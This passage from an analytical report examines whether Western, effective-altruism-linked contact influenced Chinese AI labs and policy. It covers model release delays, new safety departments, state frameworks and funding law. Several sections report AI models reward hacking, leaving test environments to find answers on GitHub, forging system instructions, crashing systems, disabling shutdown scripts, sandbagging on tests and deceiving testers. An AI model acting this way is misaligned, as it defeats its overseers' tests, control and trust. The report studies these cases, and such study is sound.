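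Loss of control is harder to test. Concordia AI uses MASK, a test of honesty, as an early warning, reasoning that a dishonest model might mislead people about its abilities or intentions. That is sensible, but a model can give dishonest answers without being able to escape human control, so the index for loss of control is probably less reliable than the one for biology, where a refusal is easy to recognize.

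In the year before the first report, the highest recorded index rose by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biology, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemistry. Models that reason step by step had become much more capable but scored about the same as other models on safety. In one biology test, only 40 percent of models refused more than 80 percent of the harmful questions.

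The companies' records differed in ways that contact doesn't explain well. For DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models, the indices for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry rose early and then fell. Since newer models are usually more capable, the fall suggests that these companies had improved their safeguards. Nobody from any of them had signed an IDAIS statement. Tencent also had no known contact, but its biology index moved in the opposite direction. Only OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting attempts to trick them. This partly supports the view, put forward on The Cognitive Revolution, that the main gap is between those two companies and everyone else. The index for loss of control rose sharply for Grok, a model from the American company xAI.

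*AI Safety in China* reported that only the safeguards against misuse were improving by May 2026. The influence of linked organizations can't easily explain this, because they had promoted work on both misuse and loss of control. Companies have more experience with preventing misuse, since training a model to refuse questions about pathogens is much like training it to refuse questions about forbidden politics. They have no equally familiar way to stop a model from deceiving its developers.

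Concordia AI reported the severalfold rise in risk indices in August 2026, just after it launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19. Changes to the platform may explain some of the rise, so the new figures may not be directly comparable with the old ones.

### Z.ai delays a model

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that it would wait two weeks before letting the public download its newest model, GLM-5.3. Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted time to test the model and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said this was the first time, to his knowledge, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay.

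Z.ai kept the most sensitive hacking features for security partners it had vetted, and trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious requests while still helping people who defend networks. It also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that the model had found in 269 open-source software projects. Defenders have only two weeks to repair their systems before anyone can download the model, and the protection is much weaker after that. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which still require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

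This is the best evidence that a company the linked organizations had reached acted on their requests. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and chief scientist, Tang Jie, had both signed IDAIS statements. In April 2026, four months before the delay, the London declaration had called on developers to give trusted defenders the strongest models first and to delay risky releases, especially open ones, and Z.ai did both.

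But OpenAI and Anthropic were already restricting their strongest hacking models, and Z.ai, which competes with them, could have copied their approach without reading the declaration. The delay also had little downside for Z.ai, and it publicized the model's abilities in the American press. None of the accounts of the release mentions advice from Concordia AI or IDAIS as a reason.

Z.ai later removed the list of vulnerabilities from its website. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, reports in the newsletter AI Under Heaven that the company now says it will publish future findings through state databases. The government regulates how companies disclose vulnerabilities, and Colville concludes that such disclosures depend on its approval. A company's public record can therefore get worse even if its managers haven't changed their minds.

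### ByteDance creates a safety department

ByteDance reportedly set up a department for AI data and safety in August 2026, but TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes most of its work as finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. The department grew out of a data team from 2023.

The October announcement had much more to do with frontier safety. Seed, ByteDance's AI model division, created a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* reports that it will work on agent safety and on preventing models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yan Lin leads it and reports directly to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui. ByteDance moved its existing Responsible AI team and some of its chatbot staff into the department, so the change partly regroups existing staff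 under a new name.

ByteDance is also hiring safety researchers. IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI* describes plans for an initial ten in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California, who would work on automated attacks, tools for explaining what models do, and test environments for agents. Seed also promised the team computing power comparable to what its main model developers get, according to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. If ByteDance keeps its promise, the computing power will matter more than the number of new employees, because safety tests on a large model need a lot of it.

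Seed gives a commercial reason, saying that safety and alignment now determine whether a company can use its models at scale. UDN's *字節跳動成立AI安全部門 防AI代理失控* also links the department to recent incidents in which agents escaped and attacked networks. The Chinese news site The Paper called Seed the first leading Chinese AI laboratory to have a separate department of this kind.

The department appeared more than two and a half years after ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, signed the Beijing red lines. If his signature had led to it, there would probably be some evidence of that influence in between, but ByteDance didn't even sign the Seoul commitments. OpenAI also uses the word "preparedness" for this kind of work, so ByteDance may have modeled the department on OpenAI's.

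### Moonshot limits hacking and DeepSeek reports cheating

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, restricted their use for offensive hacking in October 2026, according to *AI Safety in China*. The company had no recorded contact with a linked organization. Its reason isn't known, but a developer of strong coding models has an obvious interest in keeping criminals from using them.

DeepSeek changed what it published. Developers train AI agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and an agent sometimes learns to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Colville gives a well-known example from 2016, when Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, because this scored more points than finishing the race.

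Colville compared what Chinese developers disclosed about this problem in their 2026 technical papers and found DeepSeek the most forthcoming. DeepSeek reported that its model had looked for answers on the code-sharing site GitHub after being denied access through other channels. The model had also tried to forge official system instructions and had brought down some of the company's internal systems. DeepSeek has since explained how it tries to reduce reward hacking by agents, a subject that *AI Safety in China* covered in October.

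Reward hacking worries people who fear losing control of AI, but it also spoils training, because a model that copies answers from GitHub doesn't learn to solve the problem. DeepSeek had good engineering reasons to study it, and no known contact with a linked organization. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* points out that DeepSeek had already reported that its model was up to three times as easy to trick into harmful answers as comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI.

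Other companies disclosed less. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing because more capable agents "explore more aggressively", but didn't discuss whether the model left its test environment to look for answers. When an American start-up tested Kimi K3 in an environment that allowed access to GitHub, the model immediately went to the site. Colville judged MiniMax the most opaque. The company described reward hacking in mathematical proofs and realistic chatbots, but didn't say whether its agents tried to leave their test environment.

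Alibaba researchers argued in a June 2026 paper that reward hacking is an "inevitable consequence" of training a model hard toward an imperfect goal. In late September, another Alibaba paper compared how often models from Alibaba, Z.ai, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to leave a test environment to find answers. GLM-5.3 tried most often. Its developer, Z.ai, had the closest contact of any Chinese company with organizations linked to effective altruism. Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 also tried. Alibaba had a commercial reason to make a rival look bad, and it didn't measure whether the attempts succeeded.

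None of the papers reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or attacking another company. Such an incident might not become public, because China requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and the United States has no comprehensive federal duty of public disclosure.

### The nine companies compared

The table covers the companies in the SemiAnalysis study. The promises column may be incomplete, because published accounts name only nine of the 17 companies that signed the AIIA commitments, and Concordia AI doesn't identify the other two Chinese signatories at Seoul. A company marked "None identified" in the last column may still have published results, because the press accounts don't identify which companies released the 31 models with results.

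| Company | Documented contact | Known promises | Published safety work or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | IDAIS signatures by its chief executive and chief scientist, 2024; framework with Concordia AI, 2026 | Seoul; AIIA 2024 | GLM-5.3 delayed, 2026; framework for open models |
| ByteDance | IDAIS signature by its head of research, 2024; one contributor to the Singapore Consensus, 2026 | None identified | Alignment and preparedness department, 2026 |
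| StepFun | IDAIS signature by a co-founder, 2025 | None identified | None identified |
| Alibaba | One contributor to the Singapore Consensus, 2026 | AIIA 2024 | Safety chapter, 2025; papers on reward hacking and escape attempts, 2026 |
| DeepSeek | None known | AIIA 2024; reportedly absent in 2025 | Results on harmful answers; detailed account of reward hacking, 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | None known | None identified | Limits on hacking; partial account of training problems, 2026 |
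| MiniMax | None known | AIIA 2024 | Partial account of reward hacking |
| Tencent | None known | AIIA 2024 | None identified |
| Baidu | None known | AIIA 2024 | None identified |

The companies reached by this contact don't clearly do more than the others. Z.ai, ByteDance and StepFun count as reached because their executives or scientists signed statements, and two of the three made a notable change in 2026. Of the other six, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did something notable that year. If MiniMax's partial disclosures also count, two-thirds of the companies in each group did something notable.

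Alibaba is a borderline case because it has no IDAIS signatory and its only documented contact is one employee's contribution to the Singapore Consensus. Some of its research on controlling very capable AI came before that contribution, including a January 2025 paper, reported by Concordia AI, on whether a debate between two strong models could help a weaker one supervise them. If Alibaba counts as reached, three of the four reached companies acted in 2026, compared with two of the other five.

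Nine companies are too few to settle the question. If contact made no difference, and five of the nine would have acted in 2026 anyway, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to contact about 60 percent of the time, because 50 of the 84 ways to pick three companies from nine include at least two of the five. Even if StepFun had also acted, putting all three reached companies among six active ones, chance would produce that result 24 percent of the time.

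Some companies may also be in the wrong group, because any of those marked "none known" might be among Concordia AI's unnamed clients. Concordia AI had a role in the alliance behind the 2024 commitments, which DeepSeek, Tencent and Baidu signed. If advice through the alliance counts as contact, almost no large Chinese developer is left to compare as a company without contact.

The timing of the changes suggests that both groups had the same cause for acting. Z.ai delayed its model, ByteDance announced its department and Moonshot restricted hacking within three months of one another, all after the announcement of Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face. Those two events gave every developer of capable agents a reason to act, whether or not its chief scientist had attended a dialogue.

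Z.ai is the one company where contact could plausibly have made a large difference, because the contact was repeated and involved the people who run the company. But here too it is hard to tell whether contact had an effect, since Zhang Peng may have wanted Z.ai to be active on safety before he signed anything. Tang Jie has said that Z.ai's goal is superintelligence and AI that improves itself. Z.ai could pursue that goal without crossing the Beijing red lines if people approved and helped with each step, but its contact with IDAIS has not led it to give up the kind of AI that worries the other signatories most.

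## Government policy and money as rival explanations

The Chinese state paid far more attention to frontier risk in 2026 than it had in 2023. That could explain much of the growth in safety work, including at laboratories and companies that no linked organization had reached. But several of the government's advisers had signed IDAIS statements, so the policy may be partly a result of the contact. Money also complicates the comparison with the West, because Chinese law makes it hard for foreign donors to fund the kind of organizations that effective altruists funded in America and Britain.

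### Official attention since 2024

In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders set a goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The goal appeared in the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting where the Party presents its economic and social plans for the next five years. Singer and colleagues call it the Party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to then. The leaders didn't specify which dangers they meant, but listed the goal alongside public safety problems such as pandemics and cyberattacks. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official in Jiangsu province went further in a People's Daily article, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models under control.

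The Politburo's study session in April 2025 was only its second on AI. The official summary called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Xi Jinping used almost the same list when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026) made safety the second of four points, after openness, and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the same paragraph, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a complaint about American restrictions on chips. Much of the rest of the speech was about sharing AI with developing countries, to which he promised 5,000 training places.

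TC260, the national standards committee, published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and the second in 2025. It released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, guided the work and that research institutes and companies took part.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific than Xi about loss of control. Its preface describes AI systems that have begun to improve themselves, and calls for vigilance in case the technology develops faster than people can predict or control. The listed risks include models that gain unauthorized access, deceive their testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 cites models that disabled their shutdown scripts, models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed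 a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. The last example closely matches the July attack on Hugging Face, although TC260 names no model or company.

The same document makes AI development the "first priority". Its list of risks also includes countries using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. An official could therefore cite the framework to justify either testing for deceptive models or building a Chinese chip industry, and call both *anquan*.

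TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026 under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Until then, a group that also dealt with quantum computing had done most of this work. Concordia AI thinks one of the new group's first tasks may be to revise the committee's January 2025 plan for which AI safety standards to write. Zhou suggested that countries could recognize each other's test results.

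### Which steps bind companies

None of these steps requires a company to test its models for loss of control or for help with weapons.

| Date | Step | What companies must do |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Nothing; it is a goal for the government |
| February 2025 | Launch of CnAISDA | Nothing; it has no known power over companies |
| March 2026 | TC260's AI safety working group | Nothing yet; it may write standards that regulators later use |
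| July 2026 | Xi's speech | Nothing directly |
| September 2026 | TC260's framework 3.0 | Nothing; it is guidance, meant to build agreement on good practice |

The binding rules are older and mostly about content. To launch an AI product for the public, a company must get onto a government list, which had more than 6,000 approved companies by March 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. Vendors now offer to handle the paperwork for a fee, but there is no sign of a similar market for checking whether a model would help someone make a virus.

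That could change if China passes a general AI law. Two groups of legal scholars have written model laws, and in early 2026 both gave more attention to extreme risks. The model law from the group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would require developers to monitor and assess the danger of losing control of their models and to take technical steps to prevent a catastrophe. Concordia AI considers it unclear whether or when the government will adopt such a law.

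Government guidance can still influence companies. A manager at ByteDance who reads Xi's speech may expect new rules and hire safety staff early, but a company that had never heard of IDAIS would have the same reason to do so.

### How CnAISDA came about

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) grew out of a competition to become China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. An early contender, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. That September, he showed a slide at the United Nations with a name very close to CnAISDA's current Chinese name. No official announcement followed until February 2025, when the association appeared at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, promoted it publicly, calling it equivalent to other countries' safety institutes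 and saying it had "government support".

The founders brought most of the candidates together instead of choosing one. The members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the state institute that tests models. Unlike the others, the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry, has little background in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or argue for industrial development against the members who care most about safety.

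CnAISDA represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes and advises the government. It doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its British counterpart had more than 100 full-time staff and started with £50 million a year. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. It was unclear which part of the government had backed it.

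Singer and colleagues name four people as notable in building the association: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu and Zeng. All four had signed at least one IDAIS statement before the launch. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the Paris event. The association's leading figures were therefore largely people who had already taken part in the dialogues.

### Did the advisers persuade the state, or did the state use them?

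If contact with organizations linked to effective altruism affected Chinese policy, it probably did so through these four people. Xue, for example, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Singer and colleagues note that the Politburo discussed AI two months after CnAISDA's launch, and suggest that the group behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership.

The wording of a document the founders presented in Paris is better evidence. They asked scientists and governments to agree on "red lines" and to set "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. The red lines resemble those in the IDAIS statement from Beijing, and the Venice statement has an early-warning threshold. Some of the same people had signed both statements. This connects meetings run by a linked organization fairly directly to a body that the Chinese state supports.

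But the Chinese version of the document is weaker. It includes red lines, but where the English has "early warning thresholds", the Chinese mentions only early warning about dangerous systems. This may just be a loose translation, though the more demanding phrase was in the version that foreigners would read.

On the opposite view, the government acted for its own reasons and found these advisers useful. CnAISDA's design supports this view, since the association made its debut abroad, published in English and received no power over Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues, who believe its founders are sincere, describe it as a "passport" that lets the leadership take part in important conversations about AI. Xi had similar aims for the World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in July 2026 by 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Even the April 2025 study session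 ended with Xi's hopes for global rules and help for developing countries. Bishop (2025), in *Anger over Ascend guidance and "AI containment"; Golden Dome; Rare Earths*, considers that passage a good guide to how the top leaders see the competition over AI.

Security scares are another motive for AI safety work that doesn't depend on foreign advisers. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, spread quickly in China. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on February 5, and the national cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security followed in March. TC260 announced its AI safety working group on March 20 and listed agent safety among its first priorities. The committee may have planned the group long before, but OpenClaw gave officials a practical reason to want it. Kendra Schaefer said on the Trivium China Podcast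 that she thinks only a major security incident could change Beijing's approach to openly released models.

The official texts also repeat one another, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. TC260's principle on loss of control repeats Xi's list of July 2026 almost word for word, and the preface refers to four questions he asked in the same speech. Xi's list in turn follows the Politburo summary of April 2025. If a linked organization influenced any of this language, it most likely did so before the Politburo session. But the Third Plenum had already put AI beside pandemics and cyberattacks. Governments normally plan monitoring, early warning and emergency response for such dangers, so an official could have written the list without seeing anything from Venice.

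If the advisers had persuaded the state, it should eventually adopt domestic rules on the dangers they warn about. A state mainly interested in diplomacy and security would act mostly abroad, and against threats its security agencies already recognized. The record to October 2026 fits the second pattern better, although TC260's new passages on deceptive models go beyond what diplomacy required.

Asia Society published differing impressions from two people who attended the World AI Conference that July. Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts close to the regulators described safety as security and control of information. He thinks proposals about AI escaping human control are unlikely to get far in China, but that cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks is more likely to succeed. Paul Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking", and a leading safety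 researcher joked to him that they "could have been written by me". The two accounts may differ because the men met different people. Triolo spoke on a panel about international cooperation and wrote mostly about safety institutions, and people who work on safety will naturally find more significance in a speech about it than regulators do.

Triolo also noted, as a serious weakness, that there is little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory, probably China's most capable tester, has legal authority to demand a company's model before release. Giving the lab that authority would be stronger evidence that the advisers had changed policy than another speech would be.

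On balance, the state's own interests explain why it acted better than the dialogues do. The dialogues may explain some of the language and why certain experts were ready when the state acted. The government needed people who understood frontier risk and could talk to Yoshua Bengio as equals. IDAIS gave Yao, Xue and Fu practice at this, but it didn't create their standing. Yao had already won the Turing Award, and Fu had been discussing AI with American experts since 2019.

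An adviser like Fu can bring foreign ideas into China, but she also chooses which ones. In a newspaper article about CnAISDA's launch, Fu disputed Bengio's warnings about open models and argued that openness makes problems easier to find, a position that suits China's developers.

### Why foreign money is hard to spend in China

According to ChinaTalk, two laws from 2016 limit what a donor such as Coefficient Giving could do. One of them, the Overseas NGO Law, requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and public-security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80 to 90 percent of their money from abroad to getting the same share from Chinese sources in the years after the law.

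The Charity Law, which covers domestic giving, requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. Article 4 places all charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wanted private money for schools, hospitals and poor families, but it didn't want charities to become independent political organizations. A small group would fit awkwardly into this system if it warned about a danger that officials had not yet recognized.

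ChinaTalk's figures show how different giving is in the two countries:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable donations, 2023 | About $21 billion | $557 billion |
| Share from individuals | 22 percent | 67 percent |
| Share from companies | 77 percent | 7 percent |
| Billionaires | 539 | 989 |
| Billionaires' combined wealth | $2.2 trillion | $8.4 trillion |

American billionaires have about four times as much money as Chinese ones, but Americans give about 27 times as much to charity. Billionaires' wealth therefore explains only part of the gap in giving. The source of the donations may matter as much as the total. Many Western grants for AI safety are funded by a few wealthy individuals with unusual convictions, such as Jaan Tallinn. Chinese donations come mainly from companies, which need the government's goodwill and have little reason to support an obscure cause.

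ChinaTalk's figure for Western AI safety philanthropy, $250 million to $600 million a year, is its writer's own estimate and has a wide range. It equals between 0.04 and 0.11 percent of American giving in 2023. If Chinese donors gave the same share of their $21 billion to AI safety, the field would receive roughly $9 million to $23 million a year. So even if Chinese donors had cared about AI risk as much as Western ones did, they would have paid for a much smaller field. (The real share in the West is lower, since some of the money comes from outside the United States, and that would reduce the Chinese figure further.)

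The law still allows some private funding of research. Scientific research received around 10 percent of Chinese donations in 2023, or about $2 billion, and a Chinese billionaire could presumably endow a safety laboratory at a university. The restrictions most affect independent organizations and foreign donors, the combination that effective altruists relied on in the West.

### Who pays instead

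The state pays for most of the work, mainly through institutions that also do other things. Shanghai AI Laboratory has a safety program but also builds the InternLM models, so its safety researchers compete with model builders for money and computers. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry. Universities pay professors, and students can work on safety during a doctorate. ChinaTalk describes the doctoral route as underfunded and found only a handful of other positions. Tsinghua and the other members of CnAISDA pay the salaries of its experts. State funding for safety research also began before most of the contact, since it helped pay for the 2021 paper by Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and others.

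Companies pay for their own tests, and sometimes for outside help. Some Chinese firms sell safety testing as a business, and Concordia AI's consulting fees also come from companies. These customers will mostly want help with problems that could lose them money or a license, and they seem unlikely to pay for advice on whether superintelligence is a good idea.

Some Chinese AI research has Western funding. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, reported in *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) that two state-backed laboratories had written about 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. The laboratories were Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which is not the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Some of the papers acknowledged funding from the American or British government. The foundation was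 concerned with surveillance, not safety research, but its report suggests that foreign grants can support joint research through a Western university, even where a donor couldn't easily support an independent group in Beijing.

Effective altruists could also pay for work outside the mainland. A donor can cover flights to Venice, a translator in London or an analyst in Singapore without funding a Chinese non-profit. This money could support meetings and reports, but would create few jobs for the young people in Beijing whom ChinaTalk's writer met.

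### What this means for the comparison with the West

The EA explanation is partly a claim about money. Testing that part in China would require comparing Chinese groups that received large grants from effective altruists with similar groups that didn't. No such grants to Chinese research groups are known, and the law would have made them difficult. If the contact had weak results, that could be because ideas and introductions achieve little without salaries, so weak results wouldn't show that salaries were unimportant in San Francisco or Oxford.

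Government policy complicates the argument for both defenders and critics of effective altruism. A defender can't use the small number of independent Chinese safety groups as proof that the movement's money was necessary in the West, because the Chinese government also limits what such groups may do. They might have remained few even if Coefficient Giving had been free to send money.

Growth in research papers is more informative. Chinese universities and state laboratories published several times as many frontier-safety papers in 2026 as in 2023, with no known grants from effective altruists. Evidently a country can produce a lot of technical safety research without the movement's money, at least once the state has paid for the laboratories and Western researchers have published many of the ideas. It is less clear that a country could have started the field without that money. ChinaTalk's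 writer remembers that in 2019 many of these ideas sounded like science fiction and had no political appeal. Donors willing to fund such research were useful then, and Chinese researchers who entered the field later could read the results for free.

If ChinaTalk is right that state funding leaves less room for unpopular questions, the lack of philanthropy would affect how early Chinese papers appeared and how unusual they were more than how many were published.

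### The Chinese reaction to calls for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay that called for AI companies to slow down together. He wrote that this would require cooperation with China, but also that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling, and cut off remote access to data centers abroad.

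Chinese officials and state media answered within days. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun objected to "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", The Korea Times reported in *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Two state newspapers also responded. Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily accused Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company of acting together to "blunt China's AI advance" and keep investors enthusiastic. China Daily compared the companies' plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, in a passage quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

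The anger was mostly about who would slow down and who would lose access to chips. China Daily's editorial also supported the two governments' planned AI safety dialogue and urged them to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had just called for China to speed up building a system for managing AI security risks. TC260 published its warnings about deceptive and self-improving models on September 14, the same day that Guo spoke. Donald Trump attacked the idea of a slowdown too, calling it part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

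Chinese discussions of AI risk showed suspicion of America before the essay appeared. On September 10 two researchers at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, published an article on AI and national security. Colville reports that it covered opaque algorithms and mistakes by automated weapons, but that much of it was about American control of chips, "cultural colonisation" and the use of AI to encourage revolutions. He concludes that, from this point of view, almost any American activity in AI could count as a risk to national security.

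### Does a Western tie help safety advocates in China?

Contact with foreigners has helped some Chinese scientists by making frontier risk look like a serious subject. CnAISDA's founders were useful to the state partly because foreigners already knew and trusted them. No Chinese scientist is known to have lost a post for signing an IDAIS statement, and Zhou became head of TC260's working group less than a year after attending the dialogue in Shanghai.

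A tie to American AI companies is more dangerous. In the same essay, Amodei warned about losing control of AI and demanded restrictions on China's access to chips, so a Chinese professor who repeats the warning may now have to explain that he doesn't support the restrictions. Several people told Graylin that if Washington cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power. That argument serves their interests, but it is probably persuasive in Beijing. Advocates who talk about criminals and terrorists have an easier time, because people can worry about someone making a pathogen without trusting Anthropic.

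The linked organizations can't fully separate themselves from those companies. Brian Tse of Concordia AI once advised OpenAI, and his staff visited its headquarters in October 2026, weeks after China Daily's attack. So far there is no sign that Chinese officials have held this against Concordia.

Chinese AI safety groups would probably find it harder to explain taking Western money than meeting with Western organizations. ChinaTalk's writer expects Western philanthropy for AI safety to pass $1 billion a year by 2027, as Anthropic and OpenAI go public and enrich people who may give some of the proceeds away. Groups in London or Washington would welcome such donations, but a Chinese group that accepted one would be taking money made at companies that China's state media accuse of trying to hold the country back.
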